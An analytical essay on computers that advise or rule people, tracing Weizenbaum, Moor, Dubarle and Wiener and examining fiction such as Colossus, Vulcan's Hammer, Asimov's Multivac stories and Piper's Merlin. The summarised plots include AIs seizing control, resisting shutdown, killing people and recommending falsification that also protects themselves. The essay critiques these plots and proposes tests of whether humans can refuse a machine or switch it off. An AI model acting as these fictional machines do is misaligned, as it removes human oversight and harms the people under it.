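All these machines go wrong or keep secrets. An unfeeling judge that worked perfectly would be harder to fault. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, tried to explain what would be wrong with one in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and it disturbed him that people confided in it so readily. He came to believe that there are "acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans", a phrase quoted in *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (Front Porch Republic, 2025).

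In *A Response to John McCarthy*, a reply to a hostile reviewer, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he could see no limit to the intelligence a computer might reach in principle. But he argued that people learn what they know by growing up among other people. A computer has to learn in some other way, so its intelligence will always be alien to certain human concerns. It might reach the correct verdict in a court or a clinic, but on grounds that no human being should accept.

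Weizenbaum's main example was psychotherapy. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders. He feared that patients who took their troubles to a machine would come to see themselves as objects, and he did not think a treatment with that effect should be called a cure.

Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replied that an outsider may lack information, but an informed outsider can be competent. A visiting doctor may treat a remote tribe better than any of its members could, and a computer may know a great deal about infections without ever catching one. Moor would test competence by checking the record where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in betting on horses. Where they are not, he would also examine the reasons given. He cited MYCIN, a program that advised doctors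 on antibiotics and could explain its advice. In an early trial, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable. A computer judge might likewise give outstanding reasons, and Weizenbaum had not shown that it never could.

Moor has the better argument on competence. He does not really answer the worry about what machine therapy does to the patient, because even a very competent therapist can make a patient feel like an object. That worry is also a claim about effects. Somebody could investigate it by asking patients, and Weizenbaum was more certain of the result than his evidence allowed.

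Moor did set one limit, which was that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values are, or which of them come first. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that anyone can enforce this limit, because values are intertwined with the way computers make decisions.

Multivac's crime list supports her. A list of crimes to prevent reflects a view of which harms deserve attention and how much privacy people should give up to avoid them, even though forecasting looks like a factual job. Multivac added wife-beating to the list only about five years before the story begins. Gulliman expects some 2,000 cases in one day's report and thinks that perhaps 30 per cent, or 600, will happen anyway. This doesn't trouble him much, because voters judge him by the murders. He would now like Multivac to predict disease as well, and he has asked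 Multivac itself whether it could take on the extra work.

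## How advice becomes command

Multivac only sends Gulliman a list of crimes, and in principle his officers could do nothing about it. Ten years before Asimov's story, Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar, theologian and logician, had imagined a machine that would also leave people free to ignore it, but would ruin them if they did. He did so in a review of Wiener's *Cybernetics*, which had come out only two months earlier. The review appeared in the newspaper *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, under the headline "Towards the governing machine". Triclot (2010) observes in *La machine à gouverner* that the world then had almost no machines that deserved to be called computers, and France had none.

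### Dubarle's governing machine

Dubarle started from two smaller machines. One aimed anti-aircraft guns by predicting where a pilot who knew he was under fire would fly next, which suggested that a machine could forecast human behaviour, at least within limits. The other, not yet built, would play chess, which suggested that a machine could pick the best move. A larger machine might collect figures on production and markets, combine them with the psychology of the average person, and work out how the economy or public opinion would probably develop. It might then choose the most favourable policy. Dubarle thought such a machine could make up for the obvious inadequacy of politicians, though he left open whether this would be good.

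He then turned to game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. The machine would make the State the best-informed player in every such game, and everyone else would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and co-operation with the plan. *Règne machinal* (2021), by the activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints the full French text, in which he adds that the State could do this just by playing the game, without any outside violence.

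Suppose a merchant holds back 1,000 tons of wheat because he expects the price to rise. The State's machine has records of the harvest in every district and the date his bank loan is due. On its advice, the State sells cheap wheat from the public stores until that date, and he goes bankrupt. Neither the law nor the police forced him to sell, but next year the other merchants will find out what the plan requires before they buy.

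Dubarle didn't expect the machine soon. He wrote that the rules of the game in human affairs keep changing as the players react to the results, and he cited the Gallup poll's failure to foresee Harry Truman's victory that November. He could think of only two conditions that would keep the game stable enough to predict. Most people would have to be either unaware of what a few skilled players were doing to them or willing to leave their decisions to a privileged few. He feared a world state in which the "statistical happiness of the masses" required deliberate injustice, and he thought the all-powerful state in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) was a pleasant joke by comparison.

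This is the best part of the review, although it weakens what came before. If people keep changing the rules, the State will sometimes lose. A State that relies on forecasts therefore has a reason to make its citizens more predictable, for instance by keeping them ignorant. This can be worthwhile even if the machine isn't very clever.

Triclot connects Dubarle's fantasy to how French engineers thought about computers. Louis Couffignal, who led the main French project, modelled his machine on an office of human calculators, and Dubarle applied the same idea to the government of the planet. Couffignal's machine failed, and the project ended in 1952. Dubarle had already backed away from the idea in the magazine *Esprit* in September 1950, assuring readers that the means for a scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was plenty of time to think about it.

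### Wiener's answer

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener quoted most of Dubarle's argument and called the review very penetrating. But he did not expect the machine to take control of humanity by itself, since it was too crude to show even a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose. He thought the real danger was that one person or group would use such machines, "though helpless by themselves", to control everybody else.

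Wiener thought leaders could do much the same without a machine, by using political techniques as narrow and indifferent as if a machine had devised them. In his view, a kind of governing machine already existed on both sides of the Cold War, made up of policy-makers who treated the world as a game to win. He complained that Americans had plenty of know-how but very little "know-what", a sense of what their purposes should be. Such people would accept a machine's decisions without asking about the principles behind them. Wiener warned that a man who passes his responsibility to a machine will find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind".

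Wiener and Dubarle disagreed less than this suggests. Dubarle had also written about skilled players who exploit the masses, and his all-knowing State would presumably have had rulers. They differed over how good the machine would have to be. Dubarle's State wins because its machine forecasts better than anyone else can. In Wiener's version, the forecasts may be poor. A minister who announces that the computer has ruled out a pay rise may get his way even if the computer is useless, provided nobody else can question it. The danger Wiener described was more urgent in 1950, when no computer could have run a small town. He was less convincing when he treated independent machines as hardly worth fearing, and by 1960 he was himself warning that machines might act too fast for anyone to stop them.

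### Three tests

Dubarle's machine never has to give the merchant an order, and Wiener's minister gives orders that may not be the machine's at all. To find out how much power a machine has, it is therefore not enough to look at whether its output is worded as a suggestion. Three tests are more useful:

- Who carries out the decision, people or the machine?
- Can people refuse it at a cost they could reasonably bear?
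- Can they switch the machine off?

A computer that monitors the water behind a dam might begin by giving advice. It recommends opening the gates, and an engineer opens them if he agrees. Later somebody connects the computer to the gates so that it opens them itself, but the engineer has a lever to override it. This is delegation, which means that the machine's decisions take effect without anyone's approval but people can overrule them or take the job back. Finally the owners remove the lever and seal the room that contains the power supply. The computer is now in command, because nobody can refuse its decisions or switch it off, even though its answers may not have changed.

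The first test matters least in identifying command. A conscript fires his own rifle, but he is still under orders. The people in "The Evitable Conflict" likewise carry out every instruction themselves, yet the Machines rule them.

Whether a machine's answer is advice or a command also depends on whom it affects. Gulliman could ignore Multivac's list, so for him it is advice, but officers arrest Joseph Manners because of it, and he has no such choice. Most of these machine oracles advise a government, whose subjects can seldom refuse. This supports Wiener, since the officials between the machine and the public hold a good deal of the power.

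### How people lose the right to refuse

Nobody needs to seal a room for advice to turn into command. It can happen in small steps:

1. The machine's advice is always better than an official's own judgement, or everyone believes it is.
2. Refusing it therefore looks irrational.
3. Officials who refuse get the blame if things go badly.
4. They stop refusing.
5. The right to refuse then exists only on paper.

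Step 2 follows from step 1 only if the official has no information that the machine lacks. If the machine sends grain lorries over a bridge that he can see has collapsed, he would be irrational to obey. His goals may also differ from the machine's. But if the machine's record is excellent and he has only a vague feeling that it is wrong, he probably should follow its advice.

Step 4 follows easily from step 3. In an invented example, an official loses 10 points of reputation if he refuses good advice but gains only 1 if he refuses bad advice, because people seldom notice a disaster that didn't happen. If he follows bad advice he loses only 1 point, because everyone blames the machine, and if he follows good advice nothing changes. If he thinks the chance that the advice is bad is *p*, refusing is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) to him on average, or 11*p* − 10, and following is worth −*p*. Refusing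 is better for him only if 11*p* − 10 > −*p*, which means that *p* must be above 10/12, or about 83 per cent. If both mistakes are equally bad for the public, he ought to refuse as soon as *p* passes 50 per cent. An official who is 70 per cent sure that the machine is wrong will therefore follow it, which is sensible from his own point of view.

Step 3 is the weakest, because it depends on how superiors choose to treat their staff and not on how good the machine is. They could blame an official as much for following bad advice as for refusing good advice. If following bad advice also lost him 10 points, he would do better to refuse whenever *p* was above 10/21, or about 48 per cent, which is close to what the public needs. Superiors may find this hard, because an official who refuses stands out, while one who follows has done the same as all his colleagues.

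Asimov's canal engineer, Villafranca, gets the blame even though he probably followed the Machine. The governments in Jones's *Colossus* and Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer*, frightened of nuclear war, hand over their power by a formal decision rather than in small steps.

### *Colossus*

In Jones's novel, set in the 1990s, Canada and the United States have merged into the United States of North America. Professor Charles Forbin tells its President that Colossus, a computer inside the Rocky Mountains, is ready to take control of the nuclear arsenal. The President is eager to be rid of the burden. Forbin led the project but has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power. The government goes ahead because it believes that an unemotional, logical and impregnable computer will make the world safer. In the film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), directed by Joseph Sargent, the President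 assures the public that Colossus can't act in a fit of temper and can act only if there is a threat.

The transfer is irreversible, which makes some sense as a deterrent. A country deters an attack by convincing its enemy that it will strike back. If a President can switch the computer off, the enemy may hope to deceive, blackmail or frighten him into doing so. Having no switch rules this out, but it also prevents him from correcting a mistake by the computer or its designers. A switch that needed, say, five out of nine people in different places to agree would have been much harder for an enemy to exploit, and would still have let people correct mistakes.

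Colossus therefore commands the missiles from its first day, though nothing else yet, without ever having served as an adviser. It soon announces that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and asks for a direct link. Forbin is surprised by its initiative, but he thinks the request fits its task of defending the country. Guardian asks for the same link, and both governments agree to what is the last request they could have refused without serious consequences.

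The two computers begin with mathematics and are soon exchanging scientific theories beyond human knowledge, too fast for either side to follow. Both governments fear for their military secrets and agree to cut the link. The computers demand that it be restored. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas, and neither will intercept them until the link is working again. The leaders give in. The computers destroy both missiles, but the explosions kill thousands of people.

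After this the computers' demands have little to do with defending either country. They tap the hotline between Washington and Moscow and aim both arsenals at the rest of the world. They monitor Forbin everywhere with cameras and microphones, and they order the deaths of Guardian's chief scientist Kupri and several of his colleagues. Colossus then declares itself ruler of the world and tells Forbin to build an even more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight, whose inhabitants must leave.

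Colossus has no hands, so Soviet agents kill for it and engineers will build for it. Wiener had mentioned a similar idea from Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), in which machines that can't act for themselves conquer mankind by using people as their organs. He took this as a figure of speech, as it would be in most machine oracle stories, but it describes *Colossus* fairly exactly because the missiles give people an overwhelming reason to obey.

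Forbin pretends to have an affair with a colleague, Cleo Markham, so that she can carry messages to the others without Colossus listening. They plan to disable the missiles one at a time during routine maintenance. Colossus detects the sabotage, detonates a warhead that the technicians have tampered with, and punishes the country by firing a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. Forbin asks the computer to kill him. It replies that he and the rest of humanity will come to respect and even love it. He answers "Never!", but the novel's last word is "Never?"

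### Whether peace could justify its rule

In the film, Colossus tells the world in a broadcast that it will not permit war, which it calls wasteful and pointless, and promises to solve famine, overpopulation and disease. It says that people will lose only their pride, and that they will find it better to obey a machine than other people. It threatens those who resist with "the peace of unburied death".

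The offer deserves a serious answer because accepting it could save lives overall. Suppose the attack on Los Angeles kills three million people and a nuclear war would kill 300 million. If the chance of such a war without Colossus was above 1 per cent, Colossus would save more lives on average by preventing it than it took in the attack. Many people in the 1960s would have put the chance far higher. Forbin's horror doesn't refute this argument, and anyone who thinks the number of deaths matters has to take it into account.

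But the calculation treats the attack on Los Angeles as a one-time loss. Colossus keeps order by threatening cities, so it will have to destroy another one whenever somebody tests its threat, and nobody can estimate how often that will happen. The two computers carry out every nuclear attack in the plot, at a time when the American and Soviet leaders are co-operating. If Colossus wanted only to end war, it could have used its position to make both countries dismantle their missiles while each watched the other. Instead it aims them at countries that had no part in the American-Soviet conflict.

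Hobbes made one of the strongest arguments for absolute rule, but even he held that people owe obedience to a sovereign only while it protects them. The inhabitants of Los Angeles had not sabotaged anything, and their sovereign killed them to teach their government a lesson. By Hobbes's standard, the survivors in other cities have no good reason to think it protects them.

People also have no remedy if Colossus is wrong about famine, disease, or what they need. The danger of nuclear war might justify putting the missiles under a power that no single government could overrule, for a limited time and with some means of ending the arrangement, but it can't justify clearing the Isle of Wight or putting microphones in Forbin's bedroom. A gentler machine could end war without bombing anyone, as the robots do in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), but people would still be unable to refuse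 its help.

### The official who kept a secret

The governments in *Vulcan's Hammer* also give up their power out of fear. Dick published a magazine version in 1956 and the novel in 1960, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Dick, Philip K*. By then the idea needed little explanation, and he set the transfer of power in the past, as something children learn about at school. Atomic war ended in 1992 and left most of the planet in ruins. The Lisbon Laws of the following year gave absolute power to computers that people considered objective and impartial, according to The World Dick Made's *Vulcan's Hammer*. A world organisation called Unity, with eleven regional directors, carries out the computers' policies.

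*AI panopticon surveillance and dystopian worldmaking in Philip K. Dick's Vulcan's Hammer* (Kanjing He, 2025) presents the change as gradual. Governments first used the computers "in a purely advisory capacity", then came to accept that the machines made better policy than they did. But the passages the article quotes point more to the war as the cause. The nations formally agreed to hand over top-level policy because they believed another war would destroy mankind. Years of good advice may have made the computers seem suitable, but the governments agreed to obey them because they feared one another.

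In 2029 the ruling computer, Vulcan 3, lies in an underground fortress. A reader's review, Worlds Without End's *Vulcan's Hammer*, notes that only Jason Dill, Unity's managing director, has access to it. Dill is fonder of the obsolete Vulcan 2. He still prepares punched cards for it and waits up to a day for an answer. The directors have only his word for what Vulcan 3 has decided. Wiener's danger therefore exists even before the computer does anything wrong, since a dishonest man in Dill's position could govern the world by inventing instructions from Vulcan 3.

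Dill uses his position to withhold information from Vulcan 3 about the Healers, a movement led by Father Fields that is rebelling against Unity. He can't openly refuse a computer with absolute power, so he limits what it can decide about.

Dill's secrecy is defensible in one respect. Vulcan 3 does turn out to be willing to kill its opponents, and it can't order the deaths of the Healers if it doesn't know they exist. But open refusal would be much better. Because nobody else knows what Dill has withheld, nobody can judge whether he was right. The computer's other policies also become less reliable, since it is planning for a world without a rebellion.

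Dill's omissions don't keep Vulcan 3 ignorant for long. It infers from general principles of history that a movement like the Healers must exist. It also builds flying devices, the "hammers" of the title, to collect the facts Dill has left out, and later turns them into weapons. It destroys Vulcan 2. William Barris, the director for North America, joins the Healers and attacks the fortress with three fast cruisers and a hundred picked men. They fight their way to the lowest level and destroy Vulcan 3 with a bomb. Under the third test, people could still switch the computer off, but only by armed attack.

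The rebellion against Vulcan 3 is not a clear victory for human self-government, because it began with another computer's judgement. Kanjing He points out that Vulcan 2 had deduced that its successor would develop something like a living creature's drive to survive, and started the Healers' movement to oppose it. Destroying Vulcan 3 also does not by itself remove the fear of war that put it in power.

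Francis Rayer's *Tomorrow Sometimes Comes* (1951) had told a simpler version of the revolt. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Rayer, Francis G*, a general who accidentally caused a nuclear holocaust wakes from suspended animation and saves the world from a destructive computer, the Mens Magna. Mistakes like his make people want a computer in charge, but he has an advantage over everyone around him because he formed his habits before the machine ruled. A real society in that position would have to find its rebels among people who had grown up obeying the machine.

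## Trust based on reputation instead of results

The directors in *Vulcan's Hammer* can't compare the computer's answers with what happened afterwards, because they have only Jason Dill's word for what the answers were. They trust the computer because of its reputation.

Trust based on results requires a record that could have shown the machine to be unreliable. Somebody has to note what it advised, see what happened and look for failures. A machine can gain a reputation without such a record. It may have prestige because it is huge and belongs to a government, or it may be so secret that nobody has ever seen it fail. People in trouble may also believe in it because they have no other hope.

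If the machine got worse, trust based on results would eventually fall, while trust based on reputation would stay the same.

Reputation is often a good reason to trust something. Hardly anyone inspects a bridge before driving over it, and this is sensible as long as an engineer has inspected it and would have closed it if it were unsafe. In the four plots below, the people who could check the computer and warn others are lying, keeping quiet or missing.

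### The man inside Maizie

*Appointment in Tomorrow* (Leiber, 1951) is set in an America that has barely survived a third world war. A patch of glass marks the site of Washington. The public has lost faith in physicists and turned to the Thinkers, an organisation founded by Jan Tregarron and Jorj Helmuth. The Thinkers sell mental training and claim to bring back wisdom from telepathic Martians. They also own Maizie, a thinking machine that almost fills a two-storey room.

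One morning the President and five officials bring Maizie the Questions of the Day, which include logistics for a war in Pakistan, the best size for next year's sugar-corn crop and what the average Soviet citizen is thinking. Jorj types them onto a tape, which runs past thousands of relays and electric eyes into a small room at the centre of the machine. Tregarron sits there in shorts, drinking beer. He reads each question, closes his eyes for about five seconds and types an answer. Once he telephones somebody to check a point. While he works, the officials watch the Thinkers' Mars rocket take off on television. The rocket will only circle the Earth for two months, while the pilot plays with his cat and studies the wisdom he is supposed to find on Mars.

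The deception depends on the officials' awe of the machine. They whisper near it, the President feels that he is facing the living God, and a general thinks of papal infallibility. Nobody asks how last month's answers turned out, and the kind of questions put to the machine would make that hard to establish anyway. For example, a farmer can measure next year's crop, but he can't easily tell whether it was the best size.

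Some physicists who know that Maizie is a fake slip in the question "Does Maizie stand for Maelzel?" Tregarron replies that the name stands for "amazing". Johann Maelzel was the showman who exhibited the chess-playing automaton that Poe wrote about in 1836. Poe argued that the automaton held a man because it sometimes lost. That argument wouldn't work on Maizie, because setting a crop target, unlike playing chess, has no winner or loser. The Secretary of State and one of the generals both remember Poe's essay, so the officials know enough to guess the secret. The Secretary of Space calls the physicists' question a fool question and sets off to investigate them.

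The President does wonder later, and asks his secretary what they could do if there were a man inside Maizie. The secretary reminds him that the Thinkers won them the last election and drove the Soviets out of Iran by threatening to use a "Mind Bomb". In return the government has given them public money and places in the Inner Cabinet. "We couldn't do a damn thing," he concludes. The government gets votes, an apparent victory abroad and answers that carry more authority than a politician's. That morning's answers include advice on how to space its broadcasts for the mid-term elections. But exposing Maizie would now ruin the government too, so the people best placed to check the machine have a strong reason not to.

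Even the success in Iran is doubtful. Willard Farquar, the young physicist behind the Maelzel question, says the Mind Bomb was not the reason the Soviets left. If he is right, the Thinkers have taken credit for a withdrawal they did not cause.

Farquar wants to expose the Thinkers. His older colleague Morton Opperly answers that scientists have already done so thoroughly, without effect, because the Thinkers' power rests on "what the world hasn't got", such as peace and a good conscience. He says that people laugh at magicians in good times but buy from them in bad times. This is a convincing account of trust based on hope. People didn't come to believe in Maizie because of evidence, so new evidence has little effect on them.

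Jorj defends the fraud by arguing that the world was in danger and needed a thrilling demonstration of what science could do, which the academic scientists were too cautious to provide. So the Thinkers faked one, planning to build a real Mars rocket and a real Maizie when the public was ready. Jorj has invited twelve rocket physicists to start work, but Tregarron cancels the meeting without his knowledge, then tells him that the public may be ready in ten thousand years.

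Tregarron then sends Jorj on a two-year trip to "Mars" and gives his job to the physicist Farquar. He has won Farquar over with the help of Caddy, a woman who once left Farquar for Jorj. Farquar assures Opperly that he is joining the Thinkers only to destroy them from inside. Opperly wonders whether anyone else ever joined for the same reason.

Jorj defends the lie on the grounds that the Thinkers will eventually build a real machine. But the lie works so well that Tregarron has no reason to build one. A real machine might give answers he didn't like, and he would need physicists to build it.

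### Three men and a coin

Nobody hides inside the Multivac of Asimov's "The Machine That Won the War", published in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* in October 1961. It is a real computer, but it seems to have had almost nothing to do with the victory that made it famous. Earth and its allies have just defeated an enemy called Deneb, and three of the people responsible are talking in Multivac's underground chambers. Tearle (2023), in *Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov’s ‘The Machine That Won the War’*, sets out their confessions:

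1. John Henderson, the chief programmer, supplied the data. He thought the reports reaching him were unreliable, so he corrected them by intuition. Literariness' *Analysis of Isaac Asimov’s The Machine That Won the War* (2021) quotes him as saying that he juggled the figures "until they looked right".
2. Max Jablonsky, the chief interpreter, was responsible for the results. He knew that Multivac was not working properly, since the war had left it short of staff and spare parts. He corrected its output by intuition too.
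3. Lamar Swift, the executive director of the Solar Federation, made the decisions. He suspected that the reports on his desk were a "manmade interpretation of manmade data", and whenever he had a particularly hard choice to make, he tossed a coin.

The story ends with Swift's hand covering a coin. Freedman (2024), in *Dystopian Visions*, quotes the last line, "Heads or tails, gentlemen?" Tearle points out that the coin undercuts any simple moral about human intuition beating machines. The characters used intuition in place of the data and the computation, but left the decision to chance.

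Nobody planned this deception, unlike the one in Leiber's story. Henderson kept quiet because the whole war effort revolved around Multivac, and criticising it would have lost him his job, perhaps to somebody who believed the figures. Jablonsky kept quiet for the same reason. Because of this silence, Jablonsky didn't know that he was correcting answers to questions Henderson had partly made up, and neither of them knew that Swift was ignoring the result.

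The victory was real, and the public was understandably impressed. According to TV Tropes, the Denebians had no computer like Multivac, so the side with the computer won. But crediting Multivac requires showing that its advice caused Swift's decisions. If Multivac recommended an attack and Swift tossed a coin to decide, he would attack half the time whether the recommendation was brilliant or absurd, so the outcome would not show whether Multivac gave good advice.

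Swift's coin tosses had some merit as a way to make decisions. A decision is often hard because the options look about equally good, and then tossing a coin does little harm. An enemy also can't predict the result. Still, if ten of these decisions had each had one right answer out of two, the chance of getting them all right would have been 1 in 1,024. Either Earth was very lucky or the decisions mattered less than everyone thought. Tearle compares relying on the coin to relying on Multivac, because both let a leader avoid responsibility. The comparison is fair, except that Swift never believed his coin had any information about Deneb.

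Jablonsky is happy to let Multivac keep the credit for winning the war. This seems harmless in peacetime, but if another war begins, the government could trust Multivac because of that victory, and the next director might actually follow its reports.

### The search for a computer that nobody has seen

In *Graveyard of Dreams* (Piper, 1958), people trust a computer that none of them has ever seen and that, unlike Multivac, does not exist. They are the hunters for a "machine god" that Ascher found in the story. Their planet, Poictesme, was a military base in an interstellar war, and in the forty years since the troops left, it has lived largely by selling the equipment they abandoned. The leading men of the town of Litchfield believe that the computer, which they call the "Brain", planned the war and could now solve all their problems. They paid to send Conn Maxwell to university on Earth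 to find out where it was and learn to operate it.

Conn eventually met the old commander, Foxx Travis, who told him the Brain was a rumour among the troops. Headquarters never denied it because it was good for morale and might worry the enemy. The rumour convinced Klem Zareff, who led a division on the losing side. He still blames the Brain for the defeat, and he moved to Poictesme because of it.

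Conn comes home intending to tell everyone, but he gets only as far as saying that he found no mention of the Brain in any official record. His listeners are frightened for a moment, then decide that the Brain must still be classified. They would also have taken a record as proof that it existed, so no search of the archives could ever change their minds.

Conn loses his nerve and proposes building spaceships to look for the Brain on other planets. He really wants to use the ships to sell Poictesme's brandy and surplus rifles where they will fetch a good price, and then to reopen the mines and factories. He expects the old men to go on searching until they die, while the young become too busy to care. The story ends that evening, before he has started on the plan.

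The plan works in the longer version, Piper's *The Cosmic Computer* (1963), where the computer is called Merlin. Conn and his father, Rodney, set up a company to open forgotten military depots, and they let backers believe that the company's secret purpose is to find Merlin. A year and a half later, there is a colony on the industrial planet Koshchei, and a new starship is leaving with cargo. Planters are talking about clearing more land, and the fountains in Litchfield, dry for years, are running again. Merlin's only contribution to this recovery is that people believe it exists.

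Then Travis says in a newscast interview that there never was such a computer and that Conn is lying. Within hours, riots break out in the capital and a dozen other places. The government arrests Rodney for fraud and closes the banks and the stock exchange. Conn's mother, who believes that lying is always wrong, collapses unconscious. The fighting stops only after the colonists on Koshchei threaten to destroy Poictesme with old naval missiles if anyone attacks Conn's people again.

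The depots, the ship and the factories were just as useful after the broadcast, but people had supported the new economy partly because they expected Merlin to guide it, and they no longer trusted any of it.

### Merlin's forecast

Piper rescues Conn by revealing that Travis was lying and Merlin is real. It fills the fifty-foot-thick walls of an underground headquarters where the searchers have been living. Travis's former aide, Mike Shanlee, has joined them disguised as a preacher and keeps a nuclear bomb under his bed that he could not set off without killing himself.

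Shanlee explains that at the end of the war Travis's staff asked Merlin to forecast the next 500 years. The forecast stopped a little over 200 years ahead, because by then the Terran Federation, which governed almost 500 planets, would no longer exist. The staff asked what would happen if they published this. Merlin predicted that the Federation would then collapse in less than a century, through revolts and wars that would leave no civilised planet to start again from. If people didn't know, the decline would be slow and a few planets might keep enough to rebuild. Publishing the forecast would be like making an announcement that starts a run on a bank, although the Federation was going to fall anyway. Fewer than a hundred people knew, and they swore to keep it secret.

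Everyone who learns the forecast eventually lies about it or considers violence. Travis publicly calls Conn a liar for saying something Travis knows is true. At the underground headquarters, Judge Ledue wonders whether to destroy Merlin, and Kurt Fawzi, who has spent years hoping to find it, promises to shoot anyone who tries. Conn suggests secretly burning out its circuits and leaving a dummy that, like Maizie, would be a fake he controlled, telling people what they want to hear.

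Instead they agree to ask Merlin. They feed in forty years of history, and it makes the same forecast. They ask what Poictesme should do, and for the first ten years Merlin recommends almost exactly what Conn is already doing. Later steps include rearmament and the conquest of other worlds. Finally they ask what to do about Merlin itself, and the answer begins with "Falsification". Merlin supplies false data about the Federation's prospects, with corrections for insiders, and adds that after fifty years the secret will no longer matter.

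The characters think that anything Merlin predicts must come true. Yet Shanlee admits that Merlin did not predict the enemy's sudden collapse, which he blames on information arriving late. This failure is some reason to doubt its forecast of events two centuries away. Conn's group could have compared that forecast with what happened in the forty years since Merlin made it. They recheck the calculation and add the new history, but Piper doesn't mention such a comparison.

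Merlin's last answer also happens to save Merlin. Conn had been willing to let it judge its own case because, he said, a computer has no sense of self-preservation. He may be right, since falsifying its published forecasts could be best for everyone. But the public can no longer judge Merlin by those forecasts, because some will be wrong on purpose.

The secret itself may not last. About twenty people know it, and they have to keep it for fifty years, which makes 1,000 years of silence between them. Suppose each has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting it slip in any year. The chance that it survives is then 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37 per cent. (This is slightly too pessimistic, since some of them are old and will die sooner.)

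The 1958 version ends with Conn telling his father that such a computer is impossible and that he wants the young to have better dreams. Piper stops before anyone can find Conn out, so the lie has no consequences. In the novel Piper is more honest about the consequences, but he then makes the lie true. At the end Conn's mother tells her friends that he was telling the truth all along, but he had lied, because he believed there was no Merlin when he told them there was one.

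### The Old Man in the Cave

"The Old Man in the Cave", an episode of the television series *The Twilight Zone* broadcast on 8 November 1963, has a real adviser that gives correct answers. FilmAffinity credits the script to Rod Serling, from a story by Henry Slesar.

In 1974, ten years after a nuclear war, the people of a small town eat only what Mr. Goldsmith tells them is safe. He says he gets his information from an old man in a cave, whom he lets nobody else see. As The A.V. Club's *The Twilight Zone* notes, the town has survived while many others have died. The townspeople therefore have some evidence that the advice works, though they credit it to a man who doesn't exist.

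Then a band of soldiers arrives. Great Books Guy (2022) recounts that their leader, Major French, wins the town over by announcing that its forbidden food is safe. In TV Tropes' account, French eats some of the food and doesn't immediately die. The townspeople turn against Goldsmith and demand to see the old man. Fearing for his life, Goldsmith lets them into the cave, where they find a computer and smash it. According to Theme Ontology's *The Old Man in the Cave*, the food was contaminated with radioactive strontium-90, and everyone who ate it dies. Goldsmith, who ate none, survives.

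The people in the story begin to reject the computer's advice while they still think it comes from a man, because they have watched French eat. Their distrust therefore does not start with what psychologists now call algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. That tendency may explain why they later destroy the computer.

In a sense the townspeople were judging by results, but they judged badly. Surviving one meal is a poor test for a slow poison. Real strontium-90 collects in the bones and usually does its harm over years, though Serling makes it act faster. Ten years of survival was much better evidence, even if the town couldn't be sure how much of it was due to the old man. The A.V. Club's critic notes that the script leads viewers to suspect Goldsmith too, so that they are ready to side with French when he arrives.

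Goldsmith's secrecy made the mistake easier. When the townspeople found the computer, they learned that he had deceived them about his source, and it was natural to conclude that he had lied about the food too. If he had shown them the machine years earlier, some might have refused to follow its advice, but the rest would have known that it had kept them alive.

### Whether a useful lie can be defended

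Conn Maxwell has the best case for lying, and anyone who cares how the people of Litchfield live has to take it seriously. Rodney tells him that the men of the town have lost hope in everything except Merlin and won't build a starship for its own sake. Rodney looks at the rubbish on the main promenade and decides that "this is a cause worth lying for". The lie gets the men working, and they share in the benefits.

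But Conn never finds out whether the lie is necessary. He has brought home the locations of unopened depots all over the planet that would excite any salvage dealer. His sister Flora has never believed in Merlin, and she later tells him she had hoped he would come home, say it didn't exist and get everyone to work. He could have told the truth first to her and the other doubters. In the 1958 version he says that people can't lose a belief like this without getting something better in exchange, and the depot locations are something better.

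The lie also keeps the people it is meant to help from making an informed choice. Investors in Conn's company might have accepted the risks of a salvage business, but they couldn't weigh those risks while they thought the search would lead to an infallible computer. Each success also makes the truth harder to tell. If Conn had told it on the first evening, he would have disappointed a roomful of old men, but by the time Travis speaks, telling it could cause a run on the banks.

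When people discover such a lie, they also stop believing the true things that came with it. The rioters on Poictesme turn on a company that has been making them richer, and Goldsmith's neighbours discard sound advice about food. If the lie never comes out, as with Multivac, it may harm people who later rely on the machine without knowing that its successes were somebody else's.

These lies differ in what would remain if everyone learned the truth. The Thinkers would have an empty cube and a rocket that goes nowhere. Goldsmith's town would still have a computer that could identify poisoned food, if he told people about it before they were angry. Poictesme would keep its ships and factories, unless people burned them soon after learning the truth.

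## Losing the ability to do without the machine

Goldsmith's neighbours died after they stopped following the computer in the cave, so they needed it. But it had not made them weaker, because without it they would probably have poisoned themselves ten years earlier. People become dependent on a machine when losing it would leave them worse off than if they had never had it.

Suppose a town on a river gets a ferry. If the ferry sinks a year later, people go back to walking round by the old bridge. But if they have let the bridge fall down, they are cut off, which they were not before the ferry came. The ferry is equally useful in both cases, so its usefulness does not show whether the town depends on it.

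The societies in these stories become dependent by three routes:

- Skills fade. People stop practising what the machine does for them, and then stop teaching it.
- Institutions adapt to the machine. Offices close, rules change and old equipment goes for scrap, until nothing else can do the job.
- People stop wanting to choose. They could still decide for themselves, but they no longer care to.

A society with enough time and money can retrain people in skills they have lost or rebuild what has broken down, but neither will help people who don't want to manage without the machine.

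### How a good bargain turns bad

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anybody making a mistake. A machine brings a society a benefit of 10 a year, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that it fails for good. If it fails, people suffer a loss *L*, measured against the life they would have had if they had never owned the machine. On average, then, the risk of failure costs them 0.01 × *L* a year. The machine is worth using as long as

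0.01 × *L* < 10

which means as long as *L* is below 1,000.

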